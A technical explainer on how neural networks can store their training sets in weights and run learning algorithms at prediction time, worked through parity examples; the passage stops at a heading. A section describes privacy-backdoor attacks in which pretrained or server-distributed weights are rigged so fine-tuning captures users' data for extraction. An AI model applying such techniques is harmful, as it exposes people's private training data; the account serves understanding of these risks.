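# How a neural network can store its training set in its weights and run a learning algorithm on it at test time

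## What it means to store a training set and learn from it later

In supervised learning, a program receives a list of inputs with their correct labels and then predicts the labels of new inputs. The inputs might be small photographs and the labels "frog" or "truck". The list is the training set S, which consists of n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input made of d numbers and each y is its label. A learner is an algorithm A that takes S and a new input x and returns a prediction, A(S)(x).

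Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions on the training set S are correct, after which S is no longer needed. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) shows that a designer can also build a network that keeps S. Each training step copies an example into the weights, and the finished network runs a learning algorithm on the copies whenever it makes a prediction.

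The notation A(S)(x) doesn't specify when the computation happens. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, distinguishes induction, which goes from the examples to a general rule and then applies it, from transduction, which goes from the examples straight to the answer for the input at hand. With one test input and no restriction on the form of the rule, the two differ mathematically only by what programmers call currying, which rewrites a function of S and x as a function of S that returns a function of x. The difference matters in practice because a system with a rule can delete S, while a system without one has to keep S somewhere.

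A rule can discard most of the training set S, as one of Dughmi's examples shows. Points in the plane are labeled positive inside an unknown upright rectangle and negative outside it. A learner can return the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the positive points. Four numbers describe that rectangle, no matter how many points S contains.

Nearest neighbours is a familiar method that keeps every training example. To label x, it finds the stored examples closest to x and takes a majority vote among their labels. Training takes almost no computation because the method "simply stores instances of the training data" (scikit-learn documentation, *Nearest Neighbors*). Most of the computation happens at prediction time, when the method has to search those examples. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the idea to Alhazen's *Book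 of Optics* in the early 11th century. In 1967, Cover and Hart showed that, given enough data, the method's error rate is at most twice the best achievable.

A system can also train a model on the stored examples instead of taking a vote among them. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes an older procedure, known in the 1990s as local learning, which finds the test input's nearest neighbours in the training set, trains a model on only those, and then predicts. Even a linear model can fit a highly nonlinear pattern this way, because it only has to be accurate in one neighbourhood at a time. Any other learner could replace the linear model, as long as the examples are still available.

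### What one training step leaves in the weights

The basic part of a neural network is the linear layer, which multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W to produce an output ŷ = Wx. Networks stack these layers with a nonlinear function between them, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A loss function measures how wrong an output is, commonly with the squared loss, L = ½‖ŷ − y‖². The gradient of the loss contains a partial derivative for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Moving every weight a short way against its derivative therefore lowers the loss. Full gradient descent averages the gradient over the whole training set before each update, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after a single example or a small batch. In both cases the update is W ← W − η∇L, where the learning rate η scales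 the step.

For one linear layer and one example, the gradient has a very simple form. The i-th output is ŷᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, so the weight Wᵢⱼ affects only ŷᵢ, and it does so at the rate xⱼ. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (ŷᵢ − yᵢ) xⱼ, or for the whole matrix, ∇L = (ŷ − y)xᵀ.

The right-hand side is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th component of the error times the j-th component of the input. So the update adds −η(ŷ − y)xᵀ to W, and every row of that change is a scaled copy of x. The same holds for a linear layer deep inside a network, where x is the layer's input and the error is the signal that backpropagation, the chain rule applied layer by layer, computes at the layer's output.

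For example, suppose a network has one output, weights (0, 0, 0) and η = ½, and trains on x = (1, −1, 1) with label 1. The output is 0, the error is −1, and the weights become (½, −½, ½). The example can almost be read directly from the weights. However, training on x = (−1, 1, −1) with label −1 would have produced the same weights, so they record the product of label and input but not which label and input produced it. If the network then trains on a second example, (1, 1, 1) with label −1, the output is ½, the error is 1½, and the weights become (−¼, −1¼, −¼). These three numbers are the sum of the updates from both examples.

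Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write out where this leads after T steps. If eₜ is the error signal at step t, multiplied by −η, then

W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ, and so Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ(xₜ · x).

A trained linear layer can be described as comparing the new input with every training input by a dot product, then adding up the old error signals, weighted by similarity. This resembles nearest neighbours. The identity dates from the 1960s, and Irie and colleagues remark that in this form nothing from training is lost, so the only limit is retrieval.

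An ordinary network cannot evaluate the sum term by term, because that requires the list of pairs (xₜ, eₜ) and the network stores only the total, W. Many different lists add up to the same W. If the training inputs are orthogonal to one another, presenting xₜ retrieves its error signal without interference. However, at most d inputs can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, and retrieving an error signal this way requires already having xₜ.

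### Fitting the labels and storing the examples

A network fits its training set when it gives the right label for each training input. It stores the training set when a later computation can read back both the inputs and their labels. People call both "memorisation", but they require very different amounts of resources.

In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) compared how many weights a network needs to fit its training labels with how many it needs for the training inputs to be recoverable. Their main model is a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, so training changes only the second. Fitting n labels means satisfying n equations, which takes about n adjustable weights. Recovering n inputs of d numbers each means solving for d·n unknowns, which takes about d·n weights. They tested this on 100 photographs of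 frogs and trucks, with d = 3,072. The training error vanished at around 100 weights, but the reconstruction error fell only at around 300,000. With ten times that many, they recovered recognisable versions of all 100 photographs.

Fitting a training set can take even less storage. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, under mild assumptions, about √N weights can fit N labelled points if each weight has about √N bits. The total is roughly one bit per label, up to logarithmic factors, which is too few to also store high-dimensional inputs.

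Even a network with enough weights to store its training set may not store it in a readable form. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) studies a well-known method for reconstructing training data, which searches for inputs that would explain the final weights. It proves that without prior knowledge of the data, the search has infinitely many solutions. Merging two training points into one, or splitting one into two, can give a new set that explains the weights equally well. If the data do not span the whole input space, the false solutions can be arbitrarily far from the real data. This does not contradict Iurada and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a different kind of network, but it means that finding inputs that explain the weights is poor evidence that the training set can be read from them. Even where reconstruction works, an outsider has to run a long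 optimisation to recover the examples, which the network does not do in its forward pass, the single run from input to output.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. The paper separates what a model holds about its particular dataset from what it holds about the process that generated the data. As the datasets grew, the models memorised more until they reached that capacity, then memorised fewer particulars as they began to generalise. Ordinary training on plenty of data seems to lead models away from storing their training set.

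Storing the training set leaves the choice of learner open until prediction time. On some problems, that choice determines whether the predictions are any good. A fitted W is the result of one computation on the data, and if that was the wrong computation, W retains little of the information needed to fit a different learner.

### The parity problem

The standard example is the parity problem. Each input is a string of d bits. A secret subset of the positions determines the label, which is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The task is to predict the labels of new strings from labeled examples, which in effect means finding the subset among 2ᵈ candidates.

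Keeping the examples is not enough. Flipping a single relevant bit flips the label, so an input's similarity to a stored example is a bad guide to its label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if each bit of x flips with probability p and the subset has k positions, the label changes with probability ½(1 − (1 − 2p)ᵏ). For k = 20 and p = 0.1 that is about 49%, so predicting labels from nearest neighbours would be close to guessing.

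Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves the problem outright. Let cⱼ be 1 if position j belongs to the secret subset and 0 if it does not. Each example is then a linear equation in the c's, with arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose d = 3 and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0:

c₁ + c₂ = 1
c₂ + c₃ = 1
c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

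Adding the first equation to the third leaves c₃ = 1. The second then gives c₂ = 0 and the first gives c₁ = 1, so the subset is positions 1 and 3. In general, about d random examples suffice, and the running time is polynomial in d. But if each label is wrong with some constant probability, elimination fails, and the algorithm Zhao cites for that case takes time 2^O(d/log d), which is much slower than polynomial.

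Ordinary gradient training learns parities badly even with clean labels. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained from a standard random start by gradient descent with a little random noise. They proved that the number of steps needed for any meaningful progress on a k-bit parity grows exponentially in k, even though such a network can express the parity exactly with k + 1 hidden units. The usual explanation, which *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) traces through earlier work, is that the averaged gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target.

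Two models from learning theory make the contrast precise. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner receives individual examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a predictor with error at most ε. An efficient PAC learner does this with time and a number of examples polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ. In statistical query (SQ) learning, the learner submits a bounded function q(x, y) instead of receiving examples, and gets back the average of q over the distribution, accurate to within a tolerance τ. An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries, each with a tolerance of at least one over a polynomial.

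Parities are efficiently PAC-learnable, by elimination, but not efficiently SQ-learnable. The SQ result bears on neural networks because the gradient over the whole data distribution is an average of the kind SQ learners use. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent cannot learn, in polynomially many steps, the class of ReLU networks of width proportional to the input size, because that class contains the parities. Its definition of gradient descent excludes stochastic methods, however, and the SQ result does not cover SGD that takes each step from a single example. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *On the universality of deep learning*, proved that this kind of SGD can learn parities in polynomial time on a specially built network, whose starting weights encode the algorithm for finding the secret subset but do not depend on the subset itself.

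### Where the examples can stay

A learner that runs at prediction time needs its examples stored in one of three places. The first is the trained weights, where Goel and colleagues put them. The second is fast weights, which the network rewrites while it processes its input, unlike slow weights, which are set during training. The third is outside the weights, either in an external memory (a table of items that the network reads and writes) or in the context window (the text or other data that a language model takes as input in one run).

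Meta-learning is training a network on many learning tasks so that it learns new tasks well. In-context learning is learning from examples in the model's input, without changing the trained weights. For example, a language model learns in context when it receives five translated words and then translates a sixth in the same way.

In-context learning may be closer to the outer-product update than it looks. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain attention layers, which compare one item in the input with the others and add up information from them, weighted by similarity. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives weights with which a simplified, linear attention layer reproduces one gradient step on the squared loss over the examples in the context. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) starts from the same sum of error signals and inputs and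 proposes that GPT models learn from their prompts in roughly this way. The weights in the first paper prove only that a transformer could do this, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained language models do.

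## Writing examples into a weight matrix, one gradient step each

In the construction of Goel and colleagues, each training example gets its own row of a weight matrix, so it can be read back out later. An ordinary linear layer adds all its updates together in the same weights, which makes the individual examples impossible to recover. Each example has d inputs and a label, all +1 or −1. For m examples, the memory layer W has m + 1 rows and d + 1 columns, and its weights all start at zero. The first gradient step fills row 1, the second fills row 2, and so on down to the last row, which is for one extra example that the training procedure adds.

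The gradient step is plain SGD on the squared loss. The weights in the rest of the network never change during training, and their values make the gradient zero in every row of W except the one due to be written. This arrangement is the gradient gate. Goel and colleagues find suitable values by random restarts, but the memorisation phase is easier to follow if we assume the network already has them.

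### The network around W

The network first appends a constant 1 to the input, giving z = (x, 1). It then multiplies each row of W by z, entry by entry, but doesn't add up the products as a normal linear layer would. The output is a matrix of the same shape as W, with Wᵢⱼzⱼ in row i and column j.

A small network then computes a new value for each cell from the 3 × 3 patch of cells centred on it. The layer is convolutional because every patch goes through the same small network, and recurrent because the layer runs many times in succession with the same weights. At the end, an output stage converts each cell to a number and adds up the numbers to get the prediction ŷ.

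Each cell's value encodes several kinds of information at once, in base 3 with the digits −1, 0 and 1. The thirds digit holds data, so a stored bit is +1/3 or −1/3. The ninths digit marks the phase, with −1/9 for memorisation and +1/9 for computation. The smaller digits are for the Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) that the network simulates in the computation phase.

### Deriving the write

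Suppose k − 1 rows are full and the next example (x, y) arrives. The repeated layers change every cell in the grid to −1/9, whatever the example is. Their slope is 1 with respect to the cells of row k and 0 with respect to all other cells.

Near −1/9, the output stage turns a cell's value v into 18(v + 1/9). At exactly −1/9 the result is 0, so every cell contributes nothing and ŷ = 0. But the slope there is 18. For a weight in row k, the chain rule multiplies three slopes, which come from the output stage, the gate and the multiplication by z:

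∂ŷ/∂Wₖⱼ = 18 · 1 · zⱼ

For a weight in any other row, the middle factor is 0 and so is the product. The loss is ½(ŷ − y)², and its derivative with respect to ŷ is ŷ − y, which equals −y because the output is 0. With a learning rate of 1/54, the update is

Wₖⱼ ← 0 − (1/54) · (−y) · 18zⱼ = ⅓yzⱼ

Row k now contains ⅓(yx, y), which is the input multiplied by the label, followed by the label, all divided by 3. The last column removes the earlier ambiguity between an example and the same example with every sign flipped, because the last entry gives the label, and dividing the other entries by the last entry gives the input.

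The learning rate of 1/54 affects the row only through its product with the slope, so a slope of 9 and a learning rate of 1/27 would write the same row.

Holding the output at 0 ensures that every example produces a gradient of the same strength, because the labels are +1 and −1 and the output is always wrong by exactly 1. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* describes a different setup in Abbe and Sandon's construction, which Goel and colleagues built on. There, the network always outputs +1 or −1, and if the output is right, the gradient is zero and the step writes nothing.

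Abbe and Sandon get around this by having the network pick a random label for each new example, prepare to store the example with that label, and then output the opposite label. If the random label was correct, the output is wrong and the gradient step stores the example. Otherwise, the output is right and the example is lost. This loses about half the examples but doesn't bias which ones are stored. They also considered outputs of ±½, which are never exactly right, but then a step after an output with the correct sign would change a weight by −1/3 times the change after an output with the wrong sign. An output of 0 avoids both problems.

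### How the gate finds the next blank row

W itself determines the position of the next write, and the network has no counter of stored examples.

In the first of the repeated layers, a cell belongs to the row due to be written if its value is exactly 0 and the cell above it either holds data or lies beyond the top edge of the grid. The network surrounds the grid with cells of value 1/6, which the base-3 code never produces, so it can always recognise the edge. Blank rows further down don't qualify because the cells above them are also blank.

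Full rows fail the first test because their weights are ±1/3, and multiplying these by a new input of +1 or −1 can't produce a 0. If an input could be 0, the product would be 0 too, and a cell in a full row would look blank.

The layer subtracts 1/9 from each cell that passes both tests. In each following layer, the cells directly above and below the marked ones also take the value −1/9, until the mark covers the whole grid. In the worst case the mark has to spread from one end of the grid to the other, so the network needs about as many repetitions of the layer as W has rows.

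Subtracting 1/9 has a slope of 1, so the gradient passes through the cells of row k. In the other rows, the first layer leaves the values as they are but has a slope of 0. This is possible because a cell can only be −1/3, 0 or 1/3 at this point, and a function can return exactly those three values for those three inputs while being flat around each of them, like a staircase whose steps cross a diagonal line. Goel and colleagues prove more generally that a small ReLU network can match any chosen outputs and slopes on a finite list of inputs. Because the network is flat with respect to full rows, the gradient there is zero and a gradient step doesn't change them.

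After m steps the bottom row is still blank, so the network would stay in the memorisation phase. The training procedure therefore adds one more example, whose inputs and label are all 1, which fills the bottom row with 1/3. Once that row is full, the layers put the mark for the computation phase in its last cell, and the mark spreads through the grid as the other one did. When a new input x arrives, the multiplication turns the bottom row into ⅓(x, 1), which gives the learner a clean copy of x. The learner needs this copy because the other rows only contain x multiplied into the old inputs and labels, and it has to separate them.

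Filling the bottom row also stops further training steps from changing W, because no cell can be 0 any more and the gate therefore has a slope of 0 everywhere.

### Three parity examples

We can reuse the three examples from the parity problem above. In the ±1 code, −1 stands for a one and +1 for a zero, in both the inputs and the labels. The secret subset was positions 1 and 3, so the label is the product y = x₁x₃. The examples are (+1, −1, −1) with label −1, (−1, −1, +1) with label −1, and (−1, −1, −1) with label +1.

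With m = 3 and d = 3, W has four rows and four columns. The table gives 3W, to avoid fractions.

| Row of 3W | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, +1, +1, −1 | −1, +1, +1, −1 | −1, +1, +1, −1 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, +1 |
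| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1, +1, +1 |

In step 2, the extended input is z = (−1, −1, +1, +1). Multiplying by W turns the first row of the grid into ⅓(+1, −1, +1, −1) and leaves the other three at 0. The cells of row 2 are 0 and have data above them, so the first layer marks them with −1/9. The second layer marks rows 1 and 3, and the third layer marks row 4. All 16 cells are now −1/9, so the output is 0. The label is −1, so ŷ − y = 1, and the gradient for row 2 is 18 · (−1, −1, +1, +1). Subtracting 1/54 of this gradient sets row 2 to ⅓(+1, +1, −1, −1).

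We can read the example back from row 2. Its last entry is negative, so the label is −1. Dividing the first three entries by the last one gives the original input, (−1, −1, +1).

### A flat loss curve

The output is 0 for every input until the bottom row is full, so the loss is ½(0 − y)² = ½ on each of the four examples, including any already in the store. After the last step, the loss on an input is 0 if the learner's prediction is right and 2 if it is wrong.

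In this construction, the loss curve stays flat during the memorisation phase, so you can't tell from it how much of the training set is in the weights. Someone watching the curve would probably conclude that training had failed. It would be just as flat if the labels were random, because this phase copies the examples without using any pattern in them.

This is odd for gradient descent, which is supposed to lower the loss. A tiny step in the same direction would lower it. In the parity example, if the slope stayed constant, moving each weight of the row by 1/72 would bring the output to the correct label. The actual step moves each weight by 1/3, which is 24 times as far, and ends at another point where the output is 0. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their use of gradients is "far from making local greedy progress on an objective". They use the gradient to write the example to the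 right place in the weight matrix.

The training procedure also differs from normal practice in that it changes only W instead of all the network's weights, and needs to train on each example only once instead of many times. Examples arrive one at a time instead of in batches of dozens or more, because a batch of two would put both examples into the same row.

### Leaks and wrong learning rates

Suppose the gate leaks, so that 1% of each update also reaches the other rows. After step 1 of the parity example, row 1 is correct, but rows 2, 3 and 4 of 3W each contain (−0.01, +0.01, +0.01, −0.01) instead of zeros. None of them passes the test for a blank row, so no row is available for the second example.

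Loosening the test to count small values as blank would not stop the leaks from adding up, because every row collects a little of every other example. If the signs are random, the total leak from T examples grows roughly as √T. With 60,000 examples and a 1% leak, the total would be about 2.4 times the size of the stored values, and most of the information in the signs would be lost. The leak would have to be well below 0.4% for the rows to stay readable.

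Without a gate, every row would receive every update in full. If the output stayed at 0, each row of 3W would be (−1, +1, −1, −1) after the three parity examples and (0, 2, 0, 0) after the all-ones example. An ordinary linear layer would store this sum, in which the label entry is 0 and the three inputs have largely cancelled.

The learning rate has to be correct because the rest of the network responds only to particular values. At half the correct rate, the row would contain ±1/6, and +1/6 is reserved for the edge of the grid. At a third of the correct rate, it would contain ±1/9, which mark the two phases. Parts of a stored example would then signal the network to start the computation phase while most of W was still blank.

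The construction needs plain SGD, because common additions to it would do similar damage. Momentum repeats a fraction of the previous update at each step, so row 1 would keep growing after the gate had closed. With the usual fraction of 0.9, it would approach ten times its intended size. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so the oldest rows would shrink the most.

### The size of the memory layer

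W has (m + 1)(d + 1) weights, so it grows in proportion to the training set. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 pixels. If we rounded each pixel to black or white and reduced the labels to two classes, such as odd and even digits, the memory layer would need 60,001 × 785 = 47,100,785 weights.

AlexNet, the 2012 network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, had about 60 million weights. Storing MNIST alone would take more than three quarters as many, not counting any weights used for computation. The storage would also be inefficient. Each weight would hold one bit of data, but computers usually use 32 bits for a weight, so the layer would take about 188 megabytes to hold less than 6 megabytes of data. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models memorise more than one bit per weight.

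The size of the layer is consistent with Iurada and colleagues' result, and the rest of the network stays small. The number of shared weights depends on the size of the simulated Turing machine, not on the number of training examples. However, the layer has to run more times as training examples are added, and for MNIST it would run more than 60,000 times for each prediction.

Goel and colleagues suggest improving the construction by letting the size of the memory layer depend on how much memory the learner needs. Abbe and Sandon's parity network works this way. It keeps an example only if its input is not a combination of the inputs already stored, since otherwise it would add no new equation. For inputs of d bits, the network needs d(d + 1) bits to store the examples, plus a small counter. With d = 784, the examples would take about 615,000 bits, no matter how many arrived.

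However, this saving requires the network to do computation during training to select which examples to keep, and the selection rule is specific to parities. An example that adds nothing to a system of error-free equations could be very useful to a learning algorithm that has to handle wrong labels.

### Gradient gates in practical training

In Goel and colleagues' network, the gate is made of weights, and the gradient is the true gradient of the loss. Letting the training program block the gradient is much easier. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by multiplying gradients by masks, mostly zeros and ones, that depend on the training example. The masks determine which part of the network learns from which data. They don't change the forward pass, so they separate values from slopes just as the staircase function does.

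*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text through a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. During one stage of training, hazardous text updates only a designated group of experts, and general text updates only the others. Both kinds of text update the routers, which assign text to experts. The aim is to collect hazardous knowledge in experts that a developer can then remove.

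These gates sort data into broad categories, whereas the memory layer gives each example a separate place. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, come closer to separating individual examples. They first tried a strict gate in a language model, which sent updates from repeated texts to a set of memorisation neurons and all other updates to the remaining, general neurons. The model predicted new text considerably worse than a normally trained one, because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts. Removing the memorisation neurons made its predictions even worse, because the general neurons had come to depend on them.

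Their alternative gives each repeated text dedicated neurons, active only when the model trains on that text, while the shared neurons learn from everything. In models of up to 1.7 billion weights, switching off the dedicated neurons closed more than half, but not all, of the gap between the loss on repeated texts and the loss on unseen ones. The memory layer avoids this difficulty only because nothing else in the network is learning. A strict gate seems to hurt a network that also has to learn general skills by gradient descent.

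### Single examples in the weights of larger networks

Research on privacy provides the best evidence that individual examples can survive intact in realistic networks. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) studied an attacker who alters the weights of a pretrained model before publishing it. When someone else fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on their own data, the weights store some of their examples whole. An attacker with access to the finished model can then read them out. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of examples from image and text transformers. The recovered images were greyscale but recognisable, and some of the sentences were nearly perfect.

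The captured examples survived a complete training run with thousands of later updates because each unit that captured an example then stayed inactive for the rest of the run, much as a full row of W receives no further gradient. The failures also resemble those of W. When two examples from one batch reached the same unit, it stored a mixture of both. If a unit failed to shut off, later updates usually made its contents unrecoverable.

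*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model and send in weight updates so that they can keep their data private. The attacker is the server that distributes the model. Training in this setting normally uses optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, which would blend examples just as momentum would in W. The attack avoids this by giving each example its own neuron and ensuring that each such neuron is updated at most once. It reconstructed between 59% and 79% of the fine-tuning examples from four language models, including a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights.

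Both attacks worked under much more realistic conditions than Goel and colleagues' proof, with standard architectures, real text and images, and ordinary fine-tuning. But the attackers prepared the weights in advance to capture examples, so the results don't show that normal training produces such a store by itself. They also read the examples from outside the network, and neither model had layers that could find them and run a learner on them.

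## Running the learner, at prediction time or during training

After the last gradient step, the network of Goel and colleagues has stored the whole training set in W but hasn't learned anything from it. It does all the learning in the forward pass, each time it makes a prediction. The network Abbe and Sandon designed two years earlier updates a working memory during training, so it can finish most of the learning before the first test input arrives. Both designs can match any efficient learner, but they need very different amounts of memory, time and built-in machinery.

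### A Turing machine on the grid

A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of s states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table specifies the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move the head. These operations are enough to carry out any algorithm that an ordinary computer can run, with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps.

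Goel and colleagues use a machine with a two-dimensional tape, whose head can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. The tape is the grid that the network computes from W and the new input, with extra columns on the right as scratch space. The rectangular layout marks the number of examples and the length of each, so the machine doesn't need states to count them, and the same rules work for any m and d.

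In one step, the machine can only change the symbol under the head and move the head to an adjacent cell. The next value of a cell therefore depends only on that cell and its neighbours, all of which lie inside the 3 × 3 patch that the convolutional layer receives. The small network that processes each patch, called the filter, has three cases to deal with:

- If the head is on the cell, the filter looks up the rule and writes the new symbol. It also removes the head, unless the rule keeps it there.
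- If the head is on a neighbouring cell and the rule moves it to this one, the filter adds the head and the new state.
- Otherwise, the filter leaves the cell as it was.

The layer applies the filter to all cells at once, so each pass through the layer carries out one step of the machine.

For this to work, a cell's value has to encode the symbol, the phase, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's state. In the base-3 code, the 1/3 digit holds the symbol and the 1/9 digit holds the phase, as before. The 1/27 digit is 1 if the head is on the cell, and the digits after it give the state. In the computation phase, a cell with the symbol +1 has the value 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9, and a cell with −1 has −1/3 + 1/9 = −2/9. If the head arrives in a state with the code 1/81, the value rises by 1/27 + 1/81 = 4/81.

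For example, the machine has to reverse the signs in a row of the grid to recover an example whose label is −1. Suppose the rule for the state 1/81 is to write the opposite sign and move left. A row with the symbols −1, +1, +1 then changes as follows:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2/9 | 4/9 | 40/81 (head) |
| After 1 layer | −2/9 | 40/81 (head) | −2/9 |
| After 2 layers | −14/81 (head) | −2/9 | −2/9 |
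| After 3 layers | 4/9 | −2/9 | −2/9 |

The state takes up about log₂ s digits, so eight or nine base-3 digits per cell are enough for a machine with 20 states. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1995 that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines, but they packed the entire tape into a single number, which requires extreme precision. Spreading the tape over a grid avoids the need for that precision.

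### Starting and stopping the machine

When the computation phase begins, the head and the mark for that phase are both in the last cell of the bottom row. The mark spreads by one cell per layer, and the head can't move faster than that. But the head could reach a cell in the same layer as the mark, before the cell is ready. The machine therefore keeps its head still for the first step, so that the mark stays one cell ahead.

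To finish, the machine writes its prediction in the top-left cell and blanks the rest of the original grid. The output stage converts a cell value of 4/9 to +1, −2/9 to −1, and 1/9, the value of a marked blank cell, to 0, so the sum over the grid is the prediction. An unmarked blank cell would add 2 to this sum, so the mark has to reach every cell in the grid, including any the head doesn't visit. The number of layers is therefore proportional to t + m + d, where t is the number of steps the machine takes and m + d is roughly the distance the mark has to travel.

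Three of the filter's five weight matrices have 100s rows and 100s columns, where s is the machine's number of states, so the filter has about 30,000s² weights in total, or 12 million for a machine with 20 states. That is a lot for a filter that processes nine cells at a time, but even a network with trillions of units would need no more weights than this outside W and the output stage.

With the right filter, the network outputs exactly A(S)(x) for every training set S of the given size and every input x, but finding that filter is a separate problem.

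### Predicting from three stored examples

We can now finish the parity example. W holds three examples and the row of ones, and the test input is (−1, +1, +1). The network appends a 1 and multiplies the columns of W by the result, which reverses the signs in the first column. Multiplied by 3, the grid is now:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
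| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The bottom row is the test input followed by a 1. The machine multiplies each column by its bottom entry, which cancels the test input and restores the stored rows. It then multiplies the first three entries of each row by the label in the last column, which cancels the label. This gives back the three training examples:

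- (+1, −1, −1) with label −1
- (−1, −1, +1) with label −1
- (−1, −1, −1) with label +1

The next step is Gaussian elimination. In the ±1 code, adding two equations modulo 2 means multiplying them entry by entry. The product of the second and third examples is (+1, +1, −1) with label −1. Since −1 stands for 1, this is the equation c₃ = 1, so position 3 belongs to the secret subset.

Multiplying the first example by this result gives (+1, −1, +1) with label +1, so c₂ = 0. Multiplying the second example by that gives (−1, +1, +1) with label −1, so c₁ = 1. The subset is {1, 3}, and the prediction for the test input is the product of its first and third entries, (−1) · (+1) = −1.

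### The cost of learning again for each prediction

The network cannot keep the subset it has just found, because W no longer changes and the values in the grid are lost when the forward pass ends. It has to start again from the raw examples for each test input, so it would solve the same equations 10,000 times for 10,000 inputs.

How much this matters depends on the learner. Nearest neighbours and local learning can't do much before they have the test input. Elimination uses the test input only in its last step, so almost all of the repeated work is unnecessary.

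The simulation itself is far more wasteful. For a parity problem with 100 bits and about 100 examples, elimination takes around 100³, or a million, single-bit operations, which an ordinary processor can do in about a millisecond. If a Turing machine with 20 states could do the same in a million steps, which is optimistic, the network would need at least a million layers.

Goel and colleagues give the grid as many scratch columns as the network has layers, so the grid would have about 100 million cells. Each layer would apply a filter with 12 million weights to every cell. One prediction would take about 10²¹ multiplications, or two weeks on a chip that does 10¹⁵ per second. Almost all of these multiplications would only copy cells far from the head.

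Training steps take no less computation, because the network has the same number of layers in the memorisation phase. All these computational requirements are still polynomial in m, d and t, as the theorem guarantees. Goel and colleagues do not recommend building the network, and they describe the constants in their analysis as "much too large to be practical".

### Updating a working memory during training

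Abbe and Sandon treat a learning algorithm as a procedure that repeatedly takes an example and changes some of the bits in its memory. To predict, it computes an answer from its memory and the new input. If the algorithm is efficient, a polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can do each of these computations. Abbe and Sandon build these circuits into a network and use SGD to change the memory.

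The circuits must stay the same while SGD trains the network around them. This is possible because the network replaces the ReLU with an activation function that is constant at 2 for inputs above 3/2 and at −2 for inputs below −3/2. Between −1 and 1, it returns x³. The circuits use 2 for true and −2 for false. An AND gate adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. An OR gate adds 2 instead, and a NOT gate reverses the sign of its input. All of these values fall where the activation function is flat, so the gradient is zero and SGD never changes the gates' weights.

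Each bit of memory is the sign of a single weight, which is connected to the network's output by a path that the circuits can open or close. To close the path, a control unit brings the input of one unit on the path to exactly 0. The function x³ is flat there, so no gradient reaches the weight. If the path is open and the network's output is wrong, the gradient step multiplies every weight on the path by −1, which flips the bit. To update the memory, the circuits compute its next contents and open the paths of the bits that have to change.

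The circuits have to do this before the label is available, because the label affects the network only through the loss. The network therefore guesses a label and outputs the opposite, which loses about half of the examples.

Open paths also contribute to the output, which has to be exactly +1 or −1. Every open path adds the same tiny amount, so the network always has to flip the same number of bits, using spare ones to make up the number. The signal on each path is cubed several times and becomes extremely small, so the network needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, which is close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* calls this "impractically large" and notes that an activation function that raises its input to the power 11/9, instead of cubing it, would reduce the minimum to about 1,000.

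### Solving the equations as they arrive

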